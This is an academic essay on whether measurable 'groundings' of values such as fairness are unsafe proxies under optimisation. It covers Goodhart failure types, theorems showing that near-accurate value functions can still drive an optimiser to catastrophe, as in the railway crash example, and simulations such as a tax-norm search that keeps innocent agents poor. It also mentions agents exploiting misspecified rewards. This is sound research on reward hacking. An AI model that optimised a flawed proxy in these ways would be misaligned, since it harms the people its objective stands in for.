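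Papers are often just as unclear about the raters. According to Smart and colleagues, 91% of the papers don't say which group's values the AI should follow, and only 29 of the 94 report how many people did the rating. They also write that 77% of the papers with human raters omit the number. These two figures can't both be right, because 29 would then be 23% of about 126 papers, more than the 94 in the sample, but both suggest that the omission is common. Some researchers have replaced the raters with other language models, which adds another proxy. One unusually open paper in the sample says that its procedure aligns a model with the stated preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers".

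A learned reward is therefore still a proxy, and usually a less visible one, though it may be a better one. A rater who reads the messages between two neighbours might notice that the helper arrived two hours late, even if nobody had thought to list punctuality. The counts in the uHelp properties wouldn't record the delay. So the engineering defence shows that people have a better chance of finding what an explicit grounding leaves out, which is an advantage only if they can then change the grounding. It doesn't show that explicit groundings leave out less than the alternatives do.

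Smart and colleagues do not side with the defenders either. They also criticise Schwartz's theory of basic values, which Montes and colleagues build on, for treating values as universal categories that stay largely fixed in adulthood. They think values get their concrete meaning from particular situations and cultures, and they want researchers to learn from anthropologists who study values in those settings.

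### Judging by a measure and aiming at it

Goodhart's law, as Goodhart worded it, concerns measures used for control. A defender can therefore argue that a grounding is harmless as long as people use it only to judge and not to control.

There is good reason to think that judging by a measure differs from aiming at it. At first, uHelp members offer help because they want to help, so the number of offers is some evidence of their willingness. If the app starts to block members who make too few offers, some will make offers to avoid the block, and the number will be weaker evidence. Simply looking at the number would not have changed the members' reasons. Similarly, a doctor who sees an alignment score after making a decision can consider it, reject it and keep treating patients for medical reasons.

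A grounding can also help people debate policies. Noriega and Plaza propose "sandboxes", simulations in which people try out public policies before adopting them. City officials might simulate special privileges for self-driving cars, for example, and see how traffic, fuel use and the satisfaction of different groups change. The simulations are meant to show what a policy would do and to help the authorities, car manufacturers and residents agree on one, a purpose Noriega and Plaza call rhetorical. Because the simulation shows the assumptions behind each group's choice of goals and measures, a group that distrusts a high score can question the measure instead of accepting the policy.

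However, the same researchers also want to use groundings to make choices. Montes and colleagues want agents to agree on the "best" set of norms for their values. In the longer draft, they distinguish between values as evaluating devices, which tell an agent how good a state of affairs is, and as guiding devices, which help it decide what to do. They call the distinction "somewhat superficial" because the computations behind the two "can be identical". Their evaluating devices include planning a sequence of actions and estimating a new norm's effects before anyone adopts it. An agent that evaluates a hundred possible norms this way and adopts the highest-scoring one is optimizing the measure, even if its designers call the calculation evaluation.

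Noriega and Plaza take a similar step. If a finite list of variables describes the state of a system, they write, the system's ends take the form of a utility function, and its means are whatever encourages actions that lead to better scores. Designers test a policy in a sandbox, adjust it if the results disappoint them, and test it again. Each round selects for a higher score, but less strongly than a full search would, because the designers can stop once they agree on a policy. Automated norm design usually selects more strongly. Montes and colleagues describe the usual practice as an algorithm outside the system that outputs an optimal set of rules.

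The defence from use therefore applies only to particular uses of a grounding, and the grounding doesn't keep people to those uses. A hospital could rank its doctors by their alignment scores without changing the scoring software. Sometimes the use changes without anyone deciding to change it. In Nguyen's example, step counts were only information until two travellers began cancelling dinners to improve them.

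So besides asking whether a grounding is "for evaluation", a community needs to know who can act on the score, how many options the score will be used to rank, and whether the people it describes can change their behaviour to improve it.

### If the measure is the meaning

Someone could also deny that a grounding is a proxy. If "fairness" in uHelp simply means a certain ratio of requests to offers, then an agent that achieves the ratio has achieved fairness.

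This applies operationalism, a view that goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman. He worked at pressures that broke existing gauges, so he had to devise new ways of measuring them and began to wonder what "pressure" meant where no method of measurement existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he wrote in 1927 that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", meaning the procedures by which people measure it.

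Bridgman argued that, strictly speaking, different ways of measuring length define different concepts, and each should have its own name. For example, people measure a room with a ruler, but they measure the distance to the moon by timing light. He allowed scientists to keep using one name if the two methods gave the same numbers wherever both were possible, but he regarded this only as a practical convenience.

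On this view, the single mothers and the volunteers who used uHelp were using one word for two concepts. Bridgman's practical reason for sharing a word doesn't apply here either, because their measures can disagree about the same community. If two members help each other every day and the other twenty never ask for or offer anything, give and take is balanced, but two people do all the helping.

None of the researchers who propose groundings seems to hold this view. Montes and colleagues call an encoded goal a proxy, so they must think it stands in for something else. Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy also conflicts with operationalism. It puts both uHelp definitions under a single concept of fairness, and it includes "fair reward", which has no measurable property. A strict operationalist would have to say that "fair reward" doesn't yet mean anything. Still, when researchers write that a goal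 fixes the meaning of a value, it's easy to assume that whatever satisfies the goal satisfies the value.

#### What people assume when they correct a measure

Operationalism has trouble explaining how a grounding could be wrong. When the uHelp developers learned that defining fairness as balanced give and take would be unfair to older people who mostly need help, they had a reason to look for another definition. That reason can't have come from the measure, because by that measure the older people were the unfair ones. Anyone who revises a grounding because it gets fairness wrong is comparing it with a standard outside it.

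If the developers corrected nothing and merely replaced one concept with another, as an operationalist might reply, then they couldn't say that the new definition was a better account of fairness, only that they now preferred to measure something else. The reversed ratio makes this reply even less attractive. If the printed formula were the meaning of fairness, asking for more help than you offer would be fair by definition, and the single mothers would be mistaken to complain about greedy members. Calling the formula a slip assumes that the people who wrote it already meant something by "fairness".

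Sometimes a definition does settle what a term means. If a community voted that "member in good standing" in its rules means someone who has made at least one offer this year, nobody could later discover that the definition was mistaken. People could still ask whether the rule was a good one, which is the critics' question in different words.

Other writers have attacked the claim that a concept and its measure are synonymous. The psychologist B. F. Skinner wrote in *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28* (B. F. Skinner Foundation) that it "cannot be taken literally". *Operationism again*, a critique of operationalism, argues that agreement between two measures means nothing without a concept that connects them. For example, a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly might both read 37. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers and psychologists now commonly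 regard operationalism as extreme and outmoded, and calls it doubtful that Bridgman ever meant to propose a general theory of meaning.

His warnings are still useful to people who build groundings. He stressed that a concept doesn't automatically apply beyond the conditions in which people first defined it, even though the numbers have no limit. Neighbours can learn something from a count of offers when a person typed each one. If somebody writes a program that posts an offer every minute, the app can count 1,440 offers a day, but it's no longer clear that these are offers in the original sense.

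#### Construct validity

Social scientists call a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as trust or personality, a construct. A test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is meant to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out this idea in 1955. As quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), they wrote that a test needs this validation whenever people interpret it as a measure of something that is not "operationally defined".

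Since researchers can't compare such a test with the construct itself, they check it indirectly. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), an article on measurement in economics, describes Cronbach and Meehl's method. Researchers use theory and knowledge of the setting to work out what the construct should correlate with, what it should be distinct from, and how stable it should be. For example, a good measure of fairness in uHelp should probably be higher in communities with fewer complaints about greedy members, and it should not simply rise whenever people use the app more.

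Several standard checks correspond to the critics' complaints. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) explains that content validity depends on whether a test covers the whole construct or only an easily measured part of it. A subset proxy fails this check. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the opposite fault, in which something unrelated to the construct raises the score. Its example is an AI tool that improves test results through superficial fluency. In uHelp, insincere offers would raise the score in the same way.

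This approach lets a designer admit that a grounding isn't the value and then gather evidence on how well it represents the value. The hard part is deciding what to measure. *The Measurement Revolution?* points out that AI has made candidate measures easy to produce, but researchers still need theory and knowledge of the field to say what they want to measure. An engineer could likewise write fifty properties for fairness in an afternoon without knowing which of them the neighbours care about.

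However, validation doesn't make a grounding safe to optimise. Most of the evidence consists of correlations found while people behave normally, and a strong optimiser may break those correlations. A count of offers could pass every check in a community where nobody has a reason to inflate it, then become useless a month after the app starts to reward it.

People can also find fault with a measure of fairness without relying on a hidden, exact definition, even if they never arrive at a final one. *Computational ethics*, a review by researchers who want to bring the study of human moral decisions into AI, relies on reflective equilibrium, in which people look for coherence between their considered judgements and their general principles. If a principle gives a result they can't accept, they may change the principle or reconsider the judgement. The uHelp developers could work this way, looking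 for coherence between the formula and the neighbours' judgements about particular cases.

### Goodhart failures without true values

Steiner agrees with the operationalist that there is no true value that a measure could get wrong, but he doesn't conclude that the measure is always right. *Goodhart: Endgame* is the last post in his series "Reducing Goodhart". He noticed that most accounts of Goodhart's law in AI compare a proxy with people's "True Values". If such values existed as a single exact target, an AI that learned them almost correctly could still do great harm by optimising what it had learned, and teaching values to AI would seem bound to fail.

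In Steiner's view, people don't have True Values. They are physical systems, and an observer who wants to infer their preferences first has to choose how to model them and their surroundings. For example, a uHelp member might grumble every time she helps her neighbour but never refuse. An observer could model her as a generous person who likes to complain or as a reluctant helper who fears for her reputation, and both models may predict the same behaviour. Steiner thinks that even exact knowledge of her brain would leave room for different accounts of what she wants. He thinks several accounts can be acceptable at once, and he sees no need to give each a probability of being the true one, because he doesn't regard them as competing guesses about one hidden fact.

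He calls the usual picture "Absolute Goodhart" and replaces it with "Relative Goodhart", in which people can compare inferred values only with other inferred values. A Goodhart failure then occurs when optimising one reasonable account of people's values makes it diverge from the others.

Suppose researchers infer what uHelp's members mean by fairness in three ways and score the community from 0 to 1 on each. A program then chooses norms that raise only the score based on complaints. It finds that it can get a perfect score by removing everyone who complains. The results might look like this:

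| Source of the inference | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| What members complain about | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Whom they choose to help | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| What they say in interviews | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The three scores were close at first and are now far apart. An observer can see that something has gone wrong without deciding which score, if any, is the true measure of fairness.

Steiner's account also covers failures that are hard to describe as missing a target. People have preferences about how others should interpret them, which he calls meta-preferences. An AI behaves badly if it models people in a way they reject, settles conflicts between different accounts of their values in a way they dislike, or changes the world so much that it no longer makes sense to say people have preferences. Bridgman had a similar worry about physical concepts far outside their original range. Steiner doesn't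 believe such extreme changes would lead to a wonderful outcome, and he wants AI to be cautious about making them. He accepts that using people's preferences to decide how to infer their preferences is circular. He credits Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI alignment, with the idea that human preferences are under-defined.

This helps defenders somewhat, because if many accounts of fairness are acceptable, a grounding doesn't have to match one exact definition, and a small departure from someone's preferred account isn't necessarily a disaster. Steiner writes that value learning only has to end up somewhere in a "fuzzy blob" of values. But his argument is about AI that learns values. It offers little support to a designer who writes a single formula and lets an agent maximise it, because the formula is one account among many and the agent has no others to compare it with. Steiner asks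 anyone who favours a particular way of detecting values to explain how it models people and to test it against reasonable alternatives.

Critics can also answer that their argument doesn't depend on True Values. Models of Goodhart's law assume a true value function partly to give the designer the best possible case, in which there is a definite target. Without one, the designer has less to check a proxy against. Neth's Actual Balance condition also needs no such target, only a ranking of states.

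Denying that fairness exists as a definite quality also creates a problem for anyone who wants to measure it. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) adopts the psychologist Denny Borsboom's view that people can measure an attribute only if it exists and causes differences in the results. If he is right and fairness is not such an attribute, an alignment score doesn't measure how fair a community is. At most it shows how far the community satisfies a rule that some people agreed on, which may still be worth knowing. This is a problem for a designer who presents the score as a measurement of fairness, but not for Noriega and Plaza, since by "objective" they mean little more than observable.

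Steiner's remedy also has limits. One reader of his post objected that an AI can't always stay where the different accounts agree, because sometimes every option takes people into unfamiliar conditions, especially if they want AI to invent new technologies. Steiner himself lists unsolved problems, including how an AI could compare preferences between models that describe the world in different terms.

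Agreement between models is also weak evidence if they share a source. Suppose a designer infers three models of fairness from uHelp's records, which show who asked, who offered and whom the app chose. If half of the chosen volunteers stopped turning up, the records would look the same, and all three models would still classify the community as fair.

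## When optimising a grounding does harm

Critics and defenders can agree that every grounding is imperfect and still disagree about how much that matters. A mistake in a definition of fairness may do no harm when a community uses it to compare three norms, yet ruin the result when a program uses it to search through millions. To tell when optimising a grounding does harm, we need to know how the grounding is wrong and how strongly we optimise it.

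### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways optimisation can separate a measure from its goal, the simplest of which they call regressional. Suppose uHelp's count of a member's offers equals her willingness to help plus some random error, because people forget to record offers or record them twice. If the app picks the members with the highest counts, it favours those who are willing, but also those whose errors happened to raise their counts. Their willingness will therefore tend to be lower than their counts suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant think no inexact measure can avoid this. The effect is fairly mild in their simple model, because the selected members are still more willing than average.

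Extremal failures occur when very high scores come from conditions unlike those in which people first observed the link between measure and goal. In uHelp, a member who goes from one offer of help a month to three probably does more for her neighbours, but a member who makes 300 can't honour them all. Sometimes the designer's rule was too simple from the start, but the error was too small to notice at ordinary scores. In other cases, the relationship between measure and goal changes beyond a certain point.

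In a causal failure, the regulator's action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Someone who uses wind measurements to decide where to put windmills may build so many that they slow the wind. The uHelp developers would cause such a failure if they had the app post a weekly offer on every member's behalf, because the counts would rise but nobody would get more help. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, this can happen even to a regulator who understands the original relationship perfectly.

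Adversarial failures involve other people with their own aims. Some know which measure the regulator will use and distort it in advance. Others respond to a reward, as in the story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, a uHelp member might post insincere offers to escape a block.

Which of these failures can occur depends on how people use the grounding. Selection alone can cause regressional and extremal failures, so both can occur while a program compares simulated norms that nobody has adopted. Causal failures require somebody to change the world. Adversarial failures require people who can learn what earns a high score, and a simulation in which people never change their behaviour can't reveal these failures.

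### Small errors and enormous ones

Regressional failure is mild only as long as the errors are well behaved. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what happens with other kinds of error, building on an earlier analysis by El-Mhamdi and Hoang. They treat the measure *M* as the sum of the goal *G* and a discrepancy *ξ*:

$$M = G + \xi$$

In uHelp, *M* might be a member's count of offers, *G* her willingness to help, and *ξ* whatever else affects the count, such as double entries or insincere offers. To represent optimisation, Majka and El-Mhamdi keep only the cases where *M* exceeds a cut-off *m*, then raise *m*. In the remaining cases, they look at the average of *G* and whether *M* still correlates with *G*.

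The answer depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare in each. Adult height has a light tail, since nobody is three times as tall as the average person, while wealth has a heavy tail, since a few people own many thousands of times the average.

Majka and El-Mhamdi name four outcomes. With "no Goodhart", the measure stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum. In the benign case, the goal still reaches its maximum, but the correlation between the measure and the goal disappears. In the weak case, the goal gets stuck below its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum. The table gives their results, including those they take from earlier work.

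| Goal | Discrepancy | If the two are independent | In the dependent cases they studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light tail | Light tail | Benign | Benign |
| Light tail | Heavy tail | Weak, and worse with a heavier tail | Strong, and worse with a lighter tail |
| Heavy tail | Light tail | No Goodhart | Not studied |
| Heavy tail | Heavy tail | Depends on how the tails compare | Not studied |

For two light tails, they assume that *G* and *ξ* follow normal distributions with an average of zero. Let *a* be the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the discrepancy, and *c* their covariance, which is positive if the two tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. For high cut-offs, the average goal among the selected cases is roughly

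$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\; m$$

If the goal has a variance of 4, the discrepancy has a variance of 1, and the two are independent, this is 0.8*m*. A community that keeps raising its standard for offers would keep getting members who are more willing, but their willingness would rise at about four-fifths of the apparent rate.

The correlation nevertheless shrinks towards zero as the cut-off rises. The selected members all score just above the cut-off, and the small differences between them are a poor guide to who is more willing. This is a Goodhart effect by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, since the statistical relationship has collapsed, but it has harmed nobody. An auditor who checked only the correlation among the top scorers would raise a false alarm.

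Majka and El-Mhamdi prove the benign result for a goal that varies more than the discrepancy. Their formula shows why they need this condition. Suppose the discrepancy has a variance of 4, the goal has a variance of 1, and their covariance is −1.5 because the least willing members inflate their counts the most. The average goal is then (1 − 1.5) / (1 + 4 − 3) × *m*, or −0.25*m*. Raising the cut-off therefore selects members who are less willing on average, even though both tails are light.

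Even without such a connection, a heavy-tailed discrepancy can make selection useless, a failure called weak Goodhart. Suppose a few members run scripts that post thousands of offers, and willing and unwilling members are equally likely to do so. A count of 5,000 then almost certainly comes from a script and is no evidence of willingness. At very high cut-offs, the selected members are about as willing as members picked at random.

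Majka and El-Mhamdi get the strong form by constructing a case in which a low goal makes a large discrepancy more likely. The goal averages 1 and can't fall below 0. In one version, the average goal among cases above the cut-off *m* is roughly 1/*m*², so at a cut-off of 100 it is about 0.0001. If the discrepancy has a somewhat lighter tail, the average is roughly 1/*m*³, or 0.000001 at the same cut-off. This reverses the usual advice to worry most about the heaviest tails. With a lighter tail, an enormous discrepancy is so unusual that it occurs only where the goal is extremely low.

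It's hard to tell which of these cases describes a real grounding, because people observe only the measure, not the goal or the discrepancy separately. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice. In uHelp, one could at least ask what produces the highest counts. Forgetfulness and double entries can't add many offers, but a script can add any number. The alignment score limits this danger because no degree of satisfaction can exceed 1, though a member who reaches that limit with insincere offers still gets the full score.

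The analysis also covers only selection from a fixed population. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave out adversaries, so their discrepancy keeps the same distribution when the measure becomes a target. Once uHelp members learn that offers earn rewards, the size of the discrepancy and its connection with willingness may change.

### How accurate a grounding would have to be

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, examine whether any test could rule out harm by accepting only groundings that are almost always right. In their model, researchers train an agent until its value function passes a test of agreement with human values, and then let it optimise the world. When the agent's optimising power, *k*, is zero, the agent changes nothing. As *k* grows, the world is increasingly certain to end up in states to which the agent gives close to its maximum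 score.

The agent's value function is defined as catastrophic if unlimited optimising power reduces expected human value to its lowest possible level. This must hold for every starting distribution that gives every state a nonzero probability, and for every kind of optimiser the model allows. The definition is demanding, so a value function that doesn't meet it may still do considerable harm.

One of their examples is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. The humans value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last of these makes two trains crash. The agent agrees with them about the first three settings but values the crash at 1, so it will crash the trains if it optimises hard enough.

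Cross and colleagues prove that this generalises. Suppose there are finitely many states, people disagree with the agent about a limited share of them, and people consider no state perfect but some better than others. A catastrophic value function can pass any test that allows even one state to be wrong, so the researchers would have to demand complete agreement. With 20 two-position switches there are 1,048,576 settings, so requiring agreement on 99.9999% of them would still allow one to be wrong.

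The more states people consider perfect, the looser the accuracy requirement can be. Suppose people give 50 out of 1,000 states the top score of 1 and use at least three different scores overall. A catastrophic value function must then be wrong about all 50 perfect states, since otherwise some optimisers could settle on one of them, and it must also overrate a terrible state. That makes at least 51 errors, so a test that allows at most 50 would exclude every catastrophic value function.

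In their continuous model, however strict a test of this kind is, some catastrophic value function passes it. A state of the world is a point in a bounded space, and value functions change from point to point without jumps. Lowering two limits makes the test stricter: how large a disagreement it ignores, and how likely a larger one may be at a randomly sampled point.

The proof constructs one by adding a thin spike to the human value function at the worst state, so that the agent rates this state as the best. The spike covers such a small region that random samples hardly ever hit it. If larger disagreements are allowed on at most one in a million samples, the spike can be made narrow enough to affect fewer than that. A sufficiently powerful optimiser will still find the spike, because it has the highest score.

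How powerful the optimiser has to be is a separate question, which a small calculation helps to answer. Cross and colleagues describe the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies the probability of each state by *e* to the power of *k* times its score and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. In this example, a larger junction has 100,000 good settings, each worth 0.9, and one crash, which is worth 0 but which the agent scores at 1. If all settings are equally likely at first, the results are as follows.

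| Optimising power *k* | Chance of a crash | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.15% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 18% | 0.74 |
| 150 | 97% | 0.03 |
| 200 | 99.98% | 0.00 |

Up to a power of 50, the error hardly matters. Between 50 and 150, the same error in the same agent goes from very unlikely to almost certain. The agent's own score rises throughout, and a check of 1,000 random settings would have had only about a 1% chance of including the crash. A grounding that has worked well at a power of 50 may therefore still fail at 150.

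These theorems show that some value functions that pass the test are catastrophic, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe their spike as "not particularly natural" and expect that most natural value functions that pass a strict test would serve people well. Estimating the danger would require knowing how likely training is to produce each value function. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, which might make isolated spikes rare, but a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it.

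Simplicity is less reassuring when people write the grounding by hand. A short formula has no hidden spikes, but it can still give its highest scores to bad states for simple reasons. The Gini index, for example, gives its best score to a society where everyone is equally poor. A random test would probably reveal this weakness to the designer, which is an advantage a readable formula has over one with hidden spikes.

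How testers choose their samples also matters. If one state is worse than all others and the test checks that state, no value function that passes can be completely catastrophic. But Cross and colleagues point out that some could still lead to outcomes almost as bad, since the spike can be right next to the state the testers checked.

We can't determine from theory how often optimisation does harm, so we need experiments. Cross and colleagues mention several, including documented cases of agents exploiting a badly specified reward, even when supervised by a model with the right aims. They also cite Gao and colleagues, who in 2023 fitted scaling laws to the loss that results when GPT-3 language models optimise a proxy. Those experiments used learned rewards. The closest test for groundings of named values, such as equality and fairness, comes from research on norms.

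### The best norms for a society of taxpayers

In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2022) used a program to search for the norms that best promote a value in a simulated society. Its 200 agents start with random wealth between 0 and 100. At each step the program ranks them by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40. They pay tax into a common fund, the fund grows by 5%, and the agents get all of it back. Ten agents are evaders, who always try to avoid paying.

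This society has four norms. One sets a tax rate for each wealth group, and another sets the share of the fund that each group gets back. A third sets the chance of catching an evader, which can't exceed 50%, and the last sets the fine that a caught evader pays on top of the tax. The program chooses the 12 numbers in these norms.

The grounding for equality is 1 minus twice the Gini index, so perfect equality scores 1 and extreme inequality scores close to −1. For fairness, Montes and Sierra decided that evaders should suffer for evading, so they take the proportion of evaders who end up in the poorest of the five groups, double it and subtract 1. Fairness ranges from −1, when none of the ten evaders are in the poorest group, to 1, when all of them are.

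Both groundings apply only to the state of the society after ten steps. *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021), an earlier version of the work, explains that this approach ignores how the society reached that state. An agent who spent nine steps in poverty and recovered in the tenth would count as well off.

The search used a genetic algorithm. It kept a population of 100 sets of norms, picked pairs that scored well, and mixed their numbers to produce the next generation. The program estimated each score from 500 simulated runs, so a full generation required about 50,000 runs. The search could last up to 500 generations, but it stopped as soon as a candidate scored above 0.9. The "optimal" norms for equality and fairness are therefore high-scoring sets that the search found, and better ones may exist.

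Montes and Sierra ran one search for each value and two more for both together. One of these maximised the product of the two scores, with an adjustment so that two negative scores couldn't multiply into a positive one. The other maximised whichever of the two average scores was lower. The searches found these norms, with groups listed from poorest to richest:

| Target of the search | Tax rates (%) | Shares of the fund (%) | Chance of catching an evader | Fine |
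|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44% | 61% |
| Fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45% | 56% |
| Product of the two | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 31% | 77% |
| The lower of the two | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 | 45% | 85% |

The scores are easier to judge when converted back into the quantities they were calculated from. The first row below describes the society without taxes.

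| Norms | Equality score | Gini index | Fairness score | Evaders in the poorest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.33 | −0.59 | 20.5% |
| Best for equality | 0.95 | 0.025 | −0.28 | 36% |
| Best for fairness | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 96.5% |
| Best for the product | 0.71 | 0.145 | 0.88 | 94% |
| Best for the lower score | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 87% |

#### Who might reject these norms

The equality norms almost eliminate inequality, but they also let most of the evaders become the richest members of society. Montes and Sierra found this when they plotted every agent's wealth in a sample run. An evader who escapes detection keeps all their wealth and still gets a share of the fund. People who pay their taxes could reasonably object to this, and Montes and Sierra describe these norms as "very neglectful" of fairness.

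But two facts in the table weaken this as an example of harm. The equality norms raise the fairness grounding's score from −0.59, with no norms, to −0.28. And with a Gini index of 0.025, the richest evader can't be much richer than everyone else. The fairness grounding depends only on which group an evader is in, so a gap of one coin counts the same as a gap of fifty. The search also achieved equality, the value it was optimising, though critics can say that it ignored fairness, which was not part of its objective.

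The fairness norms are harder to defend. The poorest group always has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 of its members are law-abiding. Together the 40 get 2% of the fund, while the middle group gets 42%, or 21 times as much per person. Montes and Sierra suggest that the program keeps money out of the poorest group so that evaders who fall into it can't recover, but law-abiding agents who fall into it can't easily recover either.

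In effect, the program also punishes richer agents for crimes they didn't commit. Evaders who escape detection tend to rise into the upper groups, so the program taxes everyone in those groups, at rates of 72% and 66%, and sends the money to the middle, where it finds few evaders. Most law-abiding agents end up in the lower half of the wealth range.

The program could have targeted evaders more precisely by raising the fine, which only they pay, from 56% to as much as 100%. The grounding didn't favour this option, because harm to law-abiding agents doesn't affect the proportion of evaders in the poorest group. Montes and Sierra also calculated how much each norm contributed to fairness, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that credits each norm with the average improvement it brings when added to different combinations of the others. Redistribution gets 0.45, catching evaders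 0.46, fines 0.42 and tax rates 0.19. The way the fund pays out money to everyone thus matters about as much as each of the two norms that target evaders.

This looks like a Goodhart failure. Few people who want fairness towards tax evaders would accept a policy that keeps 30 innocent agents poor so that ten guilty ones stay poor too. A search over only 12 adjustable numbers was enough to find this policy, using a score that omitted the innocent. Neither of the two scores reveals the harm. The fairness score is 0.93, and even the equality score rises from 0.34 to 0.60, because the policy narrows the gap between rich and poor while making many agents poorer. Montes and Sierra noticed the harm by looking at how wealth was spread among the agents.

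Searching for both values together reduces the damage that searching for one does to the other, but the norms that maximise the lower of the two scores split society into two classes, one above 50 units of wealth and one below, with all the evaders in the lower class. Each class is fairly equal within itself, which keeps the Gini index down, but people probably would not call the society as a whole equal.

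Nobody asked people to judge these norms, so the verdicts above rest on what a reasonable person might say. Montes and Sierra present the society as a toy example and warn against reading it as real tax policy. They also expect designers to examine the results, change the groundings or norms if something looks unacceptable, and search again. The experiment supports defenders of measurable definitions in one respect, because the explicit groundings let us see exactly why the program treated innocent agents badly.

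The simulation also understates the problems a real society would have, because its agents don't reason. Evaders always evade and everyone else always pays, whatever the norms. Under the equality norms, a law-abiding agent who saw that most evaders end up rich might stop paying, which would raise the number of evaders above ten. Under the fairness norms, an agent who faces a 72% tax might hide some wealth to stay in a lower group. The simulation excludes all such reactions, and therefore all adversarial failures. Montes and Sierra expect the best norms to change once agents can decide whether to obey.

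### Tests of learned groundings

In the tax society, people wrote the groundings and the program followed them exactly. A program that learns its groundings from examples can also learn one that differs from what people meant. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested for this in their two simulated settings, the firefighter in a burning high-rise and a driver choosing routes on a map based on Shanghai's roads. They had programmed the original groundings themselves, so they could compare each learned grounding with the original.

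For each value, they trained a neural network on comparisons of trajectories (sequences of situations and actions), using 10,000 pairs in the firefighter setting and 7,000 in the road setting. The agent that generated the trajectories took a random action 80% of the time and an action favoured by the value otherwise.

They then drew 1,000 random pairs of trajectories and checked whether the learned and original groundings ranked each pair the same way. They did this for several sets of weights on the values and repeated the whole experiment ten times. The two groundings agreed on 98.7% to 99.5% of pairs in the firefighter setting, depending on the weights, and on every pair in the road setting. Two trajectories with nearly the same score counted as a tie, which affected fewer than 7% of the comparisons.

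Agreement between the learned and original groundings on random pairs is weak evidence about what happens when an agent optimises the learned one, as the theorems of Cross and colleagues show. The agent looks for the trajectories that the learned grounding scores highest, and these may include the rare ones it scores wrongly. A better test is to have an agent optimise the learned grounding and then score its behaviour by the original one.

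Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did run this test, although they designed it to show that they could copy an agent's priorities. They had an agent using the learned grounding imitate a simulated agent that followed the original one, then sampled 1,000 trajectories from each and scored them by the original rewards. When the firefighter cared only about professionalism, the original agent averaged 4.912 and the imitator 4.910. When only saving lives counted, the averages for that value were 3.500 and 3.481. Differences for mixed priorities were similarly small, and in the road setting the two agents did about equally well throughout.

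These agents did no measurable harm by optimising a learned grounding, which supports the defenders. This is weaker evidence than it might seem, though, because the fitting procedure adjusted the imitator's weights on the values until its behaviour matched the original agent's, which could hide errors in the grounding by compensating for them. In the firefighter setting this probably made little difference, because the fitted weights were within 0.002 of the true ones. In the road setting some weights were far off. One driver gave sustainability no weight, and the imitator gave it 0.148. Fuel use and travel time rise and fall together on those roads, so different weights can lead to the same routes.

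The experiments were also an easy test in other ways. The firefighter's policy gives every action some probability, so it optimises the score less aggressively than a strict maximiser would. The environment has 1,200 states and seven actions, which makes 8,400 combinations. A pool of 9,000 training trajectories of 50 steps each contains 450,000 steps. If the steps were spread evenly, the network would see each combination more than 50 times, leaving an optimiser few unfamiliar situations to exploit. The firefighter network can also only produce rewards between −1 and 1, the same range as the original rewards. Its error at any step is therefore at most 2, so the enormous discrepancies that cause trouble in Majka and El-Mhamdi's analysis can't occur.

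A more basic limitation is that the "correct" grounding was itself a set of formulas. Those formulas generated the comparisons that trained the network, so the comparisons had none of the mistakes and disagreements of human raters. The experiment shows that a program can recover a grounding that somebody has already written down in full, and can then act on it without much loss. It can't show whether the original rewards capture what firefighters mean by professionalism, and even a perfect copy would omit anything important that those rewards left out.

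Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, a later work with different co-authors. They warn that a program that learns a reward once and then optimises it "may misgeneralize after deployment", except under restrictive conditions. Their new method therefore keeps collecting comparisons from people while the agent is learning to act. This lets people judge the behaviour that optimisation produces, including any strange trajectories that a random sample would have missed.

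## Whether measuring more features solves the problem

In Montes and Sierra's tax society, the search for fair norms kept law-abiding agents poor because the fairness score did not include them. A designer who noticed this could add a measure of how those agents fare and search again. Defenders can give the same reply to the critics' whole argument, that if the harm comes from what a grounding leaves out, the grounding should include more.

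Osman and d'Inverno expect taxonomies to grow in this way. In their hypothetical example, the uHelp app at first compared a member's requests with the number of times the community chose her to help. Some members kept volunteering but nobody chose them, so the app stopped them from asking for help. The community then added a property that counts offers, whether or not anyone accepts them.

At best, measuring more features eventually produces a grounding that includes every feature that matters. The theorem about unmentioned features then no longer applies. Reducing any feature lowers the score, so the optimiser does it only if it gains more elsewhere.

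Neth points out that people use proxies because some features are difficult or impossible to measure. Even a designer who could measure every feature would still have to decide how much weight to give each one.

### Complete lists with the wrong weights

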